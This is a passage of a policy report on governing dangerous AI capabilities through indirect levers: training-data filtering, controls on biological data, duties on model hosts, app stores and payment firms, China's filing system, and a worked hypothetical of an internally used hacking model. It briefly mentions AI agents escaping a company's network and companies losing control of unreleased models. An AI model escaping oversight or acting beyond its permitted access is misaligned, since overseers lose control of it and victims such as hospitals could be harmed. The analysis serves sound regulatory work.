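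Another possible explanation is that Moonshot made its cuts too late. It built K3.1 Pro on top of K3 and cut data in the later stages of training, so the model kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Filtering the whole corpus might have removed more of that knowledge. K3's test results give this explanation some support. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found that K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on hacking tasks. The outlet suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, may be the reason. If that output contained little about hacking, K3 could have become a strong general model without learning much about it. This is untested, but specific data may matter more than Moonshot's comparison implies.

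The released model is still dangerous, whatever the explanation. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports results on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model that Anthropic had released in June, and no open-weight model had reached that level before. Moonshot aimed only to keep its open model behind the best closed ones, and it argues that defenders also benefit from a model that can find flaws in old software.

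*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports, based on wider research, that the effects of filtering training data seem to last when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering. Filtering works less well for niche scientific topics and for tendencies such as writing abusive text. It is still unclear whether it can limit hacking without also weakening defensive security work.

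A law on hazardous data therefore looks more promising for biology than for hacking. For hacking, it would at least have to cover reinforcement learning tasks as well as documents. Even then, developers could still train models on ordinary programming, the skill businesses most want from them.

### Controlling access to biological data

Published data are hard to control, so some researchers want to restrict the most sensitive biological data before publication. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. A dataset's level depends on what a model could learn from it.

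| Level | Data it covers |
|---|---|
| 0 | Most biological data, which would stay open to everyone |
| 1 | Data that teach a model general patterns in viruses, such as genetic sequences |
| 2 | Measurements of worrying traits in animal viruses, such as the ability to infect new species |
| 3 | Measurements of such traits in human viruses, such as how easily they spread |
| 4 | Data on changes that make human viruses more dangerous |

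Controls would get stricter with each level. At level 1, users might only have to register. At higher levels, the data holder would check who they are and why they need the data. It could also require them to work inside a secure computer system from which they cannot copy anything. The plan focuses on new data, such as laboratory measurements of how a mutation changes a virus.

Maiwald and colleagues provide some evidence that such narrow controls could work. When they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, a 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families. Training on the remaining families did not make up for the missing ones. However, their tests measure how well a model predicts proteins, not whether it could help someone cause harm, and much of the lost performance came from a single family, the one that models trained on unfiltered data predicted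 best.

Some developers already leave such data out. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open, a protein model, without a large set of viral proteins. These exclusions are voluntary and the data are public, so another developer can still train on them.

Researchers who support open science have several objections to restricting data. The most serious is that it could slow the response to an outbreak. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and vaccine designers started work within days. Under the five levels, a sequence alone would probably need only registration. But researchers also need to know quickly whether a new variant spreads faster or escapes vaccines, and those measurements would be at level 3 or above. An access system would need a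 way to release data in an emergency, with someone on duty to approve it.

Restrictions also make results harder to check, because other laboratories can't repeat an analysis without the data. They could be unfair to countries that supply data and then have to apply abroad to use it. Those countries might stop sharing, as Indonesia did with bird flu samples in 2007. It stopped sending them to the World Health Organization because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

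Supporters can answer that scientists already accept some controls. GISAID, the main database for flu and coronavirus sequences, requires users to identify themselves, and researchers must apply for access to many collections of human genetic data. But such controls have to be in place before the sensitive data are produced. In late 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to withhold details of bird flu experiments. Officials had no practical way to give those details only to scientists who needed them. In 2012 the board reversed its advice, and the journals published revised papers.

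### Checking a private corpus

If a law required developers to filter their training data, someone would have to check that they had. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers mention filtering out harmful material, but none explains precisely what it removed or how it measured success. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive". The public summaries that Europe and California require are too general for such a check.

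An inspector would therefore need access to the corpus, perhaps on the developer's premises. If the inspector drew a million documents at random from a filtered corpus of a billion and found nothing hazardous, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about three documents in a million were hazardous. The whole corpus could still contain up to about 3,000 hazardous documents, which could be enough for a capable model to learn from. The inspector would do better to search for specialist terms first and sample mostly from the documents that contain them.

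The developer could also show the inspector a cleaner corpus than the one it used. To make this more difficult, the law could require the developer to record a digital fingerprint of every data file before training starts. The inspector could then confirm that the files had not changed, although proving that the model trained on only those files would be harder.

### Measuring the filter's errors

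A filter can miss hazardous documents or remove harmless ones, and a single accuracy figure hides both. Take a corpus of a billion documents in which one in 10,000 is hazardous, or 100,000 in total. Suppose the filter catches 95% of them and wrongly removes 1% of the harmless documents:

- It misses 5,000 hazardous documents.
- It removes 95,000 hazardous documents and about 10 million harmless ones.

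The filter classifies about 99% of documents correctly, but fewer than 1% of those it removes are hazardous. A developer could remove fewer harmless documents by setting a higher threshold for removal, but the filter would then miss more hazardous ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such errors among the main obstacles to filtering, along with cost and damage to dataset quality. A regulator would have to set a limit for each kind of error and accept that reducing one kind tends to increase the other.

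The labelled documents used to measure a filter's errors also have to be realistic. Chen and colleagues compared several filters on documents written by an AI model, and a large model that followed written instructions performed best. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful questions instead of lower. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike the real ones. A law should therefore require developers to measure errors on real documents that experts have labelled.

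Rathi and Radford's best filter disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens and still worked well, but when they deliberately added more errors, even a small increase made it much less effective. Removing more text could make up for a poor filter if the model was large enough, but this also weakened the model's other abilities somewhat.

### Testing the finished model

The most informative test compares two models that differ only in the filter. Maier suggests asking other developers to report the same comparison as Moonshot. For a filter on the whole corpus, that would mean training the model twice, which would add about $53 million to the cost of a model like Meta's largest Llama 3.1. A regulator could accept a comparison between two smaller models, but filters have had different effects on models of different sizes, so the result might not hold for the full model.

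Even without a comparison, the regulator can test the finished model for the ability itself. This would also detect skills that the model picked up from harmless data. The law would then partly be a limit on capability, and officials would have to define what counts as a dangerous ability, which a data rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When a model can look the material up

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The models trained on filtered data did well. Extra training to suppress the topic made them much worse at using the summaries, so filtering and this extra training complement each other. But no combination held up when the researchers both supplied the summaries and retrained the model.

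How much a model's ability to look things up weakens a data rule depends on what people can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could read the same page without the model's help. The model adds more when the material is technical and scattered, because it can collect the material and explain it to a beginner. Controls on access to new biological data would also help, since a model can't look up unpublished data.

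A developer that runs its own model can restrict what the model searches for and watch for suspicious requests. It could also give vetted scientists a version that can consult sensitive databases, or one that has learned the material removed from the training data. Rathi and Radford found that a developer could add such data back without restarting training. A developer can do none of this once an open-weight model is on someone else's computer, so a law should require the developer to test the model before release with the reference material supplied.

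## Placing duties on model hosts and app stores

An open-weight model usually reaches the public through a model host. A developer that keeps its parameters private often relies on an app store, because many people use chatbots on their phones. Some hosts and apps also need a payment firm to process card payments. All three kinds of intermediary could refuse to support a dangerous model, but each has different information about the model and can withhold a different service.

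| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can withhold | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model host | The files, the description, the uploader's account and the number of downloads | Downloads, search listings, and tools for running the model on the site | Every copy that people have already downloaded |
| App store | The developer's identity, the app's code, and what the developer declares about its use of data | New downloads and updates | Apps already on phones, the developer's website, and the model on its servers |
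| Payment firm | The business, its sales and roughly what it sells | Card payments | The models, and any site that can manage without cards |

A host can best examine a model because it has the parameters and could run the same tests as an outside laboratory. An app store receives much less, since a chatbot app mostly passes messages to the developer's servers. The developer can replace the model there without sending the store a new version of the app.

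### How hosts decide what to remove

In 2022 the machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan forum known for hate speech, and used it to post over 30,000 messages there. He uploaded the model to Hugging Face, which had no policy for such a case. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) recounts that the chief executive first offered to leave the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the demo. Staff then blocked all access, explaining that they had found no licence or access restriction that would limit the model to research.

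Gorwa and Veale compared Hugging Face with GitHub, which hosts software of all kinds, and Civitai, which specialises in image generators. Hosts generally preferred to make a controversial model harder to use rather than remove it. They could disable the demo, leave the model out of search results, or require an account. These steps may put off someone who is merely curious, but anyone who can still download the file can run it elsewhere.

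With **gated access** on Hugging Face, a developer can require people to accept a contract and give their contact details before they download a model. Meta gated Llama 2 using a list of approved email addresses. But Hugging Face did not verify the contact details, and a gate fails once one approved user shares the file. Meta had offered the first LLaMA model only to researchers, but people soon put it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central host.

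Licences can forbid particular uses of a model. The OpenRAIL licences, which Hugging Face has promoted, prohibit uses such as predicting who will commit a crime. Between September 2022 and January 2023, the share of Hugging Face's model pages with such a licence rose from 0.54% to 9.81%. A host can enforce the licence against a modified model that someone uploads to its site, but it has no way to know whether a police force is running the original on its own computers to make such predictions.

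When deciding on **takedowns**, a host has to judge a model by its intended use, by misuse that has already happened, or by what someone could do with it. Intended use is the easiest to check, because the host only has to read the description, but the uploader can lie. In 2023, Civitai sent images from models of real people or minors to a human reviewer, but only if the uploader had labelled the model as depicting them. Judging potential use would require testing. A safety rule would have to cover potential use, because uploaders are unlikely to disclose that a general-purpose model also gives good advice on viruses.

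A host may also fail to enforce a clear rule. Hugging Face bans sexual images of people who have not consented. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, audited its image-editing Spaces, which are web pages where people can use a model without downloading it. Their organisation, AI Forensics, reports that only 3% of the audited Spaces showed any sign of checking the images they produced. Of the requests the researchers monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The audit relied partly on a language model's judgements and excluded private and gated Spaces, so the exact figures are uncertain.

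Hosting deepfake pornography tools on Spaces is a worse failure than missing a harmful download, because Spaces run on hardware that Hugging Face provides, where it could filter the output. The company's executives have called deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice", according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, but they had not put working safeguards in place. After the audit, a member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked Hugging Face how it reviewed such tools before they became public. A law could require hosts to carry out that review.

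### Civitai's loss of card payments

Many of the models on Civitai are adapters, small files that adjust an existing image generator, for example to make it draw a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 2,400 new adapters and other models for imitating real people in December 2024. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 imitated individual women. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that 33,804 of the 221,304 Civitai files it surveyed imitated real people.

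Civitai had banned sexual images of real people in 2023, but in spring 2025 its payment firm pushed it to also restrict some adult content and models of real people. The firm was still not satisfied and, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), stopped processing its card payments on 22 May, a day earlier than announced. Users could no longer pay by card for memberships or for the site's currency, which they spent on generating images. Civitai offered cryptocurrency and bank transfers instead, and kept the new restrictions because other card processors would not start talks without them.

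Within days, Civitai banned all models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited new American and European laws as well as pressure from payment firms, so the payment cut-off does not fully explain the ban. Tensor.Art, a similar site, also responded to such pressure by restricting pornographic and celebrity models, as described in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. In an October post, Civitai (2025) announced a separate site without adult content, where customers could again pay by card.

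The ban removed at least 50,000 models from Civitai, but users had time to save copies. They uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A separate website let people look up a deleted model and find its new address. The reporter found the copies by entering Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models into that website, which Hugging Face could also have done.

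Models are often copied between hosts. Across eight hosts, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 image models advertised for uses that the major hosts prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content or the copying of protected characters. This total counts each version and copy separately, so there are fewer distinct models. About 41% of the 23,947 were on more than one host, and 12% were still available after their original host had banned them. Many banned models remained available through CivArchive, which has no content policy and links to copies on other sites. Many models moved there on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

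Payment firms got Civitai to change its rules quickly, much as they had closed the accounts of shops that advertised through spam. But people can copy a model without paying anyone. The firms also acted against content they did not want to be associated with, so they might not object to a host that gave away a model with excellent hacking skills but no adult content. A host that earns its money from large corporate customers could also depend much less on card payments.

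### The German notice against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers a chatbot through a website and an app, and sends its users' data to China. The GDPR allows companies to send personal data there only if it will have protection equivalent to the EU's. In May 2025 Berlin's privacy regulator told DeepSeek to meet this requirement, stop the transfers or withdraw its app from German stores, but DeepSeek did not comply.

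Regulators usually punish GDPR violations with fines, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no office in the EU. The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) instead notified Apple and Google on 27 June that the DeepSeek app was illegal content. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commissioner issued a notice to Apple and Google* lists three other German states whose regulators joined the notice. Blocking an app for this reason would be new, according to heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores*.

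The legal basis was the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. Its definition of illegal content includes information connected with an unlawful service, so the regulator could argue that the app was illegal because of what happened to users' data. Article 16 lets anyone report illegal content to a company that hosts it. The company must review the report promptly and carefully, and tell the sender its decision. It does not have to agree with the report, but if it ignores a well-founded one, it can lose its protection from liability for content that other people supply.

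Google told Reuters that it had received the notice and was reviewing it. It is unclear what the two stores finally decided. South Korea's experience suggests that removal would have had a limited effect. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns, and restored them in April. During the suspension, existing users could keep using the app, and others could use the website.

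The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether app stores should judge complicated data protection disputes, and warns that non-binding notices could make an app illegal in one EU country while it remains acceptable in another. This is a good argument for using a formal order, which a court can review. An app store can't inspect DeepSeek's servers or easily assess the powers of Chinese officials, so in practice it would have to trust the regulator anyway.

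As with other privacy rules, a company could resolve the objection in the notice without making the model safer. For example, DeepSeek publishes the parameters of its main models, so a German company could run one on its own servers without sending any data to China.

### How the Digital Services Act applies to model hosts, chatbots and search engines

The DSA's rules on illegal content also apply to model hosts. A host has no general duty to search its site for illegal uploads, but it can become liable if it learns about one and doesn't remove it. According to Gorwa and Veale, a notice counts only if it is precise enough for a diligent company to recognise the problem without a detailed investigation. A notice about an illegal photograph can often meet that standard. A claim that a model can produce such photographs, or help design a virus, may need scientific tests. Gorwa and Veale suggest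 standard "evidence packs" that would set out what proof to send. For a dangerous biology model, however, the evidence could itself be hazardous, so it would have to go to a government laboratory rather than to the host.

The Act's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gorwa and Veale thought in 2023 that Hugging Face probably had fewer users than that, because developers download models from it and then serve a much larger public elsewhere. A host can therefore distribute models that affect hundreds of millions of people and still count as a fairly small platform.

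ChatGPT easily passes the threshold, with 159 million reported monthly users, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. It was less clear whether ChatGPT counted as a search engine, since it writes answers instead of listing links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that this should depend on what the service does for its users. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

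OpenAI will have to assess the service's risks every year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit. The risks include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children and public security. Since public security is on the list, the Commission could ask how OpenAI prevents ChatGPT from helping someone plan an attack. OpenAI must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks before launching it. The Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

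The Commission said in 2025 that the same rules could cover large AI models built into a service it had already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. Google Search and Microsoft's Bing have both been designated since 2023, so this would include the answers that AI writes for their users.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission to settle many questions only as it supervises ChatGPT. One difficulty is how a notice can identify the content it concerns, because, unlike a web page, an answer that ChatGPT writes for one person has no public address and may never appear again.

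The Act remains a poor tool for controlling what developers build. Its strictest duties depend on the number of users, so a new chatbot with 10 million users avoids them however capable it is. The Act also regulates services rather than models, so it doesn't cover a system that a company uses only internally. The AI Act fills some of these gaps by placing duties directly on developers.

### China's filing system

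China requires providers to complete a filing process similar to approval before they release a chatbot to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, this applies to generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a condition officials interpret broadly. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*, providers file the algorithm with the central internet regulator and the generative AI service with the regulator's provincial office.

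By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Another 481 apps that use an already filed model had completed a simpler local registration. Providers must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, the regulator added 72 services and 49 apps in March and April, which would bring the totals to 868 and 530.

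A provider has to submit a security assessment, which it can carry out itself or commission from another company. A technical standard published in February 2024, and followed by a similar national standard in 2025, sets out the tests:

- **Sources of training data.** The provider samples each source before using it, and must reject it if more than 5% of the content is unlawful or harmful.
- **The training data as a whole.** People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software, such as a keyword filter, also checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass.
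- **The model's answers.** People check its answers to at least 1,000 questions, drawn from a larger set that covers 31 risks. At least 90% must be acceptable.
- **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should.

The last test is useful because a provider could otherwise pass by making its model refuse almost everything. But most of the 31 risks concern politics, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights. The pass marks are also too low for rare but dangerous material. If 2% of a billion-document corpus were unacceptable, that would be 20 million documents, far more than a capable model might need to learn a dangerous skill.

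App stores help enforce China's AI rules. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before the 2023 rules took effect. Since September 2025, China has also required app stores to ask whether an app generates content with AI and, if so, to check the developer's documents on labelling that content. The store only has to confirm that the documents exist, so it doesn't need to judge the model.

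The rules exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally, or sell it only abroad, without filing under these rules. The exemption makes sense for a government mainly worried about what its citizens read, but it would be a serious gap in a law meant to prevent a model from escaping its developer's control or helping its owner carry out an attack.

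### Over-removal and private censorship

A host that fears liability may remove lawful material. In October 2020 the American recording industry asked GitHub to remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. GitHub complied, then restored it after a public outcry and legal advice that the program did not break the law cited in the request. GitHub also set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest such requests. Few hosts could afford to do the same; Civitai, for example, reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023.

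Automated checks would also make many mistakes. Hugging Face had more than 300,000 model pages in August 2023. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have to review 3,000 harmless models. Curl and Rozenshtein think platforms should be responsible for content that clearly breaks a rule, but not for judgements they can't make reliably at scale.

Political speech is especially vulnerable. In 2023 Hugging Face removed models that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, relying on the licence of an underlying program, which prohibited political uses. 404 Media's *Hugging Face removes singing AI models of Xi but not of Biden* found that similar models of the American president were still online. Hugging Face later said that the rights holder had requested one of the removals. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether Chinese officials were involved. They doubt that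 a host should enforce whatever conditions a developer puts in a licence.

Large platforms may also have conflicts of interest. In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed code that demonstrated flaws in Microsoft's email software, although researchers routinely publish such code once a fix is available. Google would have a similar conflict if it had to decide whether to keep DeepSeek, a competitor of Gemini, in its app store.

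The DSA partly addresses this objection by requiring platforms to explain removals and, unless they are very small, to offer an appeal. The Act does not place these duties on card processors. Civitai complained that payment firms treated sites with adult content as high-risk even when the content was legal and moderated, but it could only look for another processor. A government that wants payments cut off should therefore have to issue an order that the business can challenge in court.

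Judging whether a model has dangerous abilities is difficult, so the law could also give that job to a regulator instead of the host. The developer of a large open-weight model would have to get it tested, and the regulator would review the results. Before publishing the model, the host would only have to check that the regulator had cleared it, much as Chinese app stores check labelling documents. If the duty applied only above a compute threshold, a host would have a few dozen models to check instead of hundreds of thousands. However, someone can retrain a cleared model to restore a dangerous skill, sometimes for less than $100, and upload the result as a small adapter. Hosts would still need a way to respond to reports about these adapters.

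### Copies that people have already downloaded

Removing a model can help even after people have saved copies, if most of the harm comes from casual users. Someone who wants to make a fake nude picture of a classmate may give up if the tool is no longer easy to get, and the archive of Civitai's deleted models was harder to find and use than Civitai. This argument is weaker for biological weapons, where one determined group with a saved copy could do enormous damage.

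Hosts could make copying harder by sharing lists of banned files. Each file has a digital fingerprint, so a host can recognise an exact copy even if it has been renamed. But changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, and sites such as CivArchive might refuse to take part. Developers and users can also use file-sharing networks, where no company controls the downloads.

Very large models are harder to copy than adapters. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 3 trillion parameters, takes up 1.5 terabytes, 10,000 times as much as a 150-megabyte adapter. That size might deter a hobbyist, but anyone with enough chips to run the model can also afford the storage.

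A check before publication would do much more than a takedown afterwards, because until a model is published, the developer may have the only copy. The check would work only if the other major hosts applied the same rule, and even then the developer could publish the model on its own website. A law would therefore have to put the main duty on the developer and use the host as a second check. Even a successful refusal to host a model might delay access to its capabilities by only a few months if another developer then released an equally capable model.

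## Checking whether indirect rules would stop a dangerous system

Before passing a set of rules, lawmakers can imagine a dangerous system and work out which rule would stop it. Suppose a company in California has built a language model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. The company owns a data centre with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and trained the model for 72 days, using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The training text, which includes program code, was licensed, in the public domain, or written by another of its models. The company has revenue above $500 million, spends $700 million a year on frontier AI research, and has never trained a larger model. Only its own staff use the model, mostly to speed up their research.

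An employee could use the model to attack a hospital. AI agents running on the model could also escape the company's network during a task, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

### Which duties the company has

| Rule | Does it give the company a duty? | Would it prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No. The company has not put the model on the EU market. | No |
| California's SB 53 | No. The training run was half the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. | No |
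| California's SB 27 (a bill) | No. The company spends less than $1 billion on frontier research. | No |
| US rules on chip exports and remote access | No. The chips stay in the United States and nobody rents them. | No |
| Identity checks by cloud providers (proposed in 2024) | No. The company is American and has no cloud provider. | No |
| Copyright law | Yes. It met this duty by buying licences. | No |
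| Privacy law | Possibly, because licensed text can contain personal data. | No. Removing the names would not remove the hacking skill. |
| Public summaries of training data | No. The company offers the model to nobody. | No |
| A ban on hazardous training data (an idea, not a law) | Yes | Probably not. Models learn much of their hacking skill from ordinary code. |
| Duties on model hosts and app stores | No. Neither is involved. | No |
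| Permits for the data centre | Yes | No. Officials approve the building and its power supply. |
| Liability for damage | Only after an attack | Only if the fear of lawsuits makes the company more careful |

New York's RAISE Act would probably miss the company too, because its requirements are largely similar to those of SB 53, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. Officials could easily find the data centre, but its permits would contain no information about the model.

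That leaves liability and the criminal law on hacking. The company could not escape a damages suit in California by arguing that the AI acted on its own. But Curl and Rozenshtein point out that under this approach victims suffer the harm first and then have to seek compensation, and that it can come too late when a harm happens quickly. If an attack could disable a hospital's computers overnight, the hospital needs someone to stop it beforehand.

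### Changing one fact at a time

If the company rented its chips, a cloud provider would have a record of the training run. At $2 per chip per hour, the rental would cost about $69 million. From the bill alone, the provider could calculate only that the run used at most 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold and more than double the true figure. But no American rule requires the provider to check an American customer's training run. Renting would help only if a new law required the provider to share its records or let a regulator order the provider to cut off the company.

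Releasing the model as a public chatbot would change much more. If the company offered it in the EU, the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk would apply. These include testing the model, and a test of hacking ability could reveal the danger, so this is the first change that brings a duty likely to prevent harm. California would also require a description of the training data, but SB 53 would still not apply. The company could avoid the European duties by not offering the chatbot in the EU, as Meta did with a model for images and text. Its staff might also have used the model for months before the release.

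Publishing the parameters in the EU would bring the same European duties, because the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk. After publication, though, regulators would have little left to control. If the model were the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 and took up one byte per parameter, it would fit on a single server with eight H100s, which would cost about $16 an hour to rent. Eight chips are about 1% of the number that triggers the American remote-access rule, so no supplier would have a reason to look closely at the customer.

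Basing the company abroad could make the rules stricter or looser, depending on the country. If its headquarters were in Shanghai, it could not buy the chips without an American licence. It could rent up to about 760 H100s in a foreign data centre without the supplier needing a licence, but training the model on them would take more than five years. An indirect rule would therefore seriously delay the dangerous model, but it would delay a harmless model of the same size just as much, and the company might find chips that had already reached China. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that he had not known that Megaspeed was diverting Nvidia chips there. Chinese law would not fill the gap, because its filing rules exempt internal models.

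A company in Paris could buy the chips much more easily. It might also have duties under the AI Act, but the text is ambiguous. One recital exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The company and the Commission could therefore disagree about whether it had to disclose such a model if it used the model only internally.

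### Five general weaknesses

The example shows five ways in which indirect rules can fail:

1. They measure a proxy. The same model is above the threshold for systemic risk in Europe and below the one for frontier models in California, and neither number measures how well it can hack. The proxy also gets worse as algorithms improve.
2. They may serve another purpose. The company satisfied copyright law by paying authors, who had no reason to ask what else the model could do.
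3. They miss internal use. Most of them depend on a transaction, such as a chip sale, a rental, an upload or a public release. A company that already owns its chips and keeps its model has very few transactions to regulate.
4. They move activity elsewhere. The company can buy chips if renting brings more scrutiny, or avoid Europe if release there brings more duties.
5. They lose force once the parameters are public, because users no longer depend on the developer or on a large supply of chips.

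Internal use is a serious gap because developers can now use one model to help build the next, so a company could go through several generations before releasing anything. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". They argued that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

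The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI, to track how AI systems autonomously research and develop later systems, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill responds to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The government could learn through monitoring that companies like the one in the example exist, but someone would still need the power to stop them.

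### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Even successfully blocking one developer may not keep an ability from becoming available elsewhere for long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched an open-weight model's score on an index of test results. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the first closed model to reach its score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

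The gap changes from day to day. It was 64 days when Kimi's parameters came out on 4 November, and it had since grown by 29 days, to 93, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it was released, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months since January 2026 on its capability index. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests may be the better guide. None of these figures measures hacking or biology alone. An open-weight developer may also hold back a dangerous skill, as Moonshot tried to do.

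If a regulator blocked the release of one of the best closed models, people might be able to download something about as capable within three to ten months. The delay could be longer if open-weight developers had been relying on the blocked model's output to train their own. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An internal model can therefore be further ahead of open models than a public one is. That gives regulators more time to act, but only if they know the internal model exists.

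Once equally capable models are public, limits on computing power also do less to stop people from using them. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls at least ninefold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $12 in two years. A limit on chips would hardly affect someone who needed only one copy of a model, though it could still slow someone who wanted to run thousands at once.

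### Using these powers against a cautious developer

A government can also use its power over suppliers to punish a developer for being careful. Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defence work. AIChief's *Senate Democrats push to enshrine Anthropic’s AI guardrails on weapons, surveillance* contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI, which signed a deal with the Pentagon.

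In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

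The government's argument has some force, because a supplier that can change or restrict a model after delivery could affect a military operation that depends on it. But many developers that run their own models can do this, so the argument would let officials exclude almost any of them. Senator Adam Schiff, who opposed the designation, said the Pentagon had targeted Anthropic for insisting on policies that most Americans support.

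An order to a chip seller or cloud provider could be misused in the same way. A law that allows such orders should list the permitted grounds, such as a failed safety test or a refusal to be tested, and give the developer a quick appeal to a court. Vague grounds such as "national security" would let a government cut off a company that refused to remove its safeguards.

Rules on the models themselves carry the same risk. The Trump administration already operates what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. As of October 2026, the administration had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models the system covered. A developer that doesn't know the rules can't easily challenge a refusal.

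### Three bills that would judge the model itself

In December 2026 members of Congress had three major proposals for evaluating frontier models. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Developers could still build, subject to checks, systems that the proposed ban on superintelligence would forbid.

The table is based on the account by Hashim and colleagues, except for the last row, which is an assessment of what officials would need from suppliers and platforms.

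| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan | A bill from Senator Schiff | A discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators who work inside the companies |
| What the government could block | Dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Any advanced model that lacks approval | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
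| When | No general requirement for approval before release | Before release | Before internal or external deployment, with emergency orders to halt a model |
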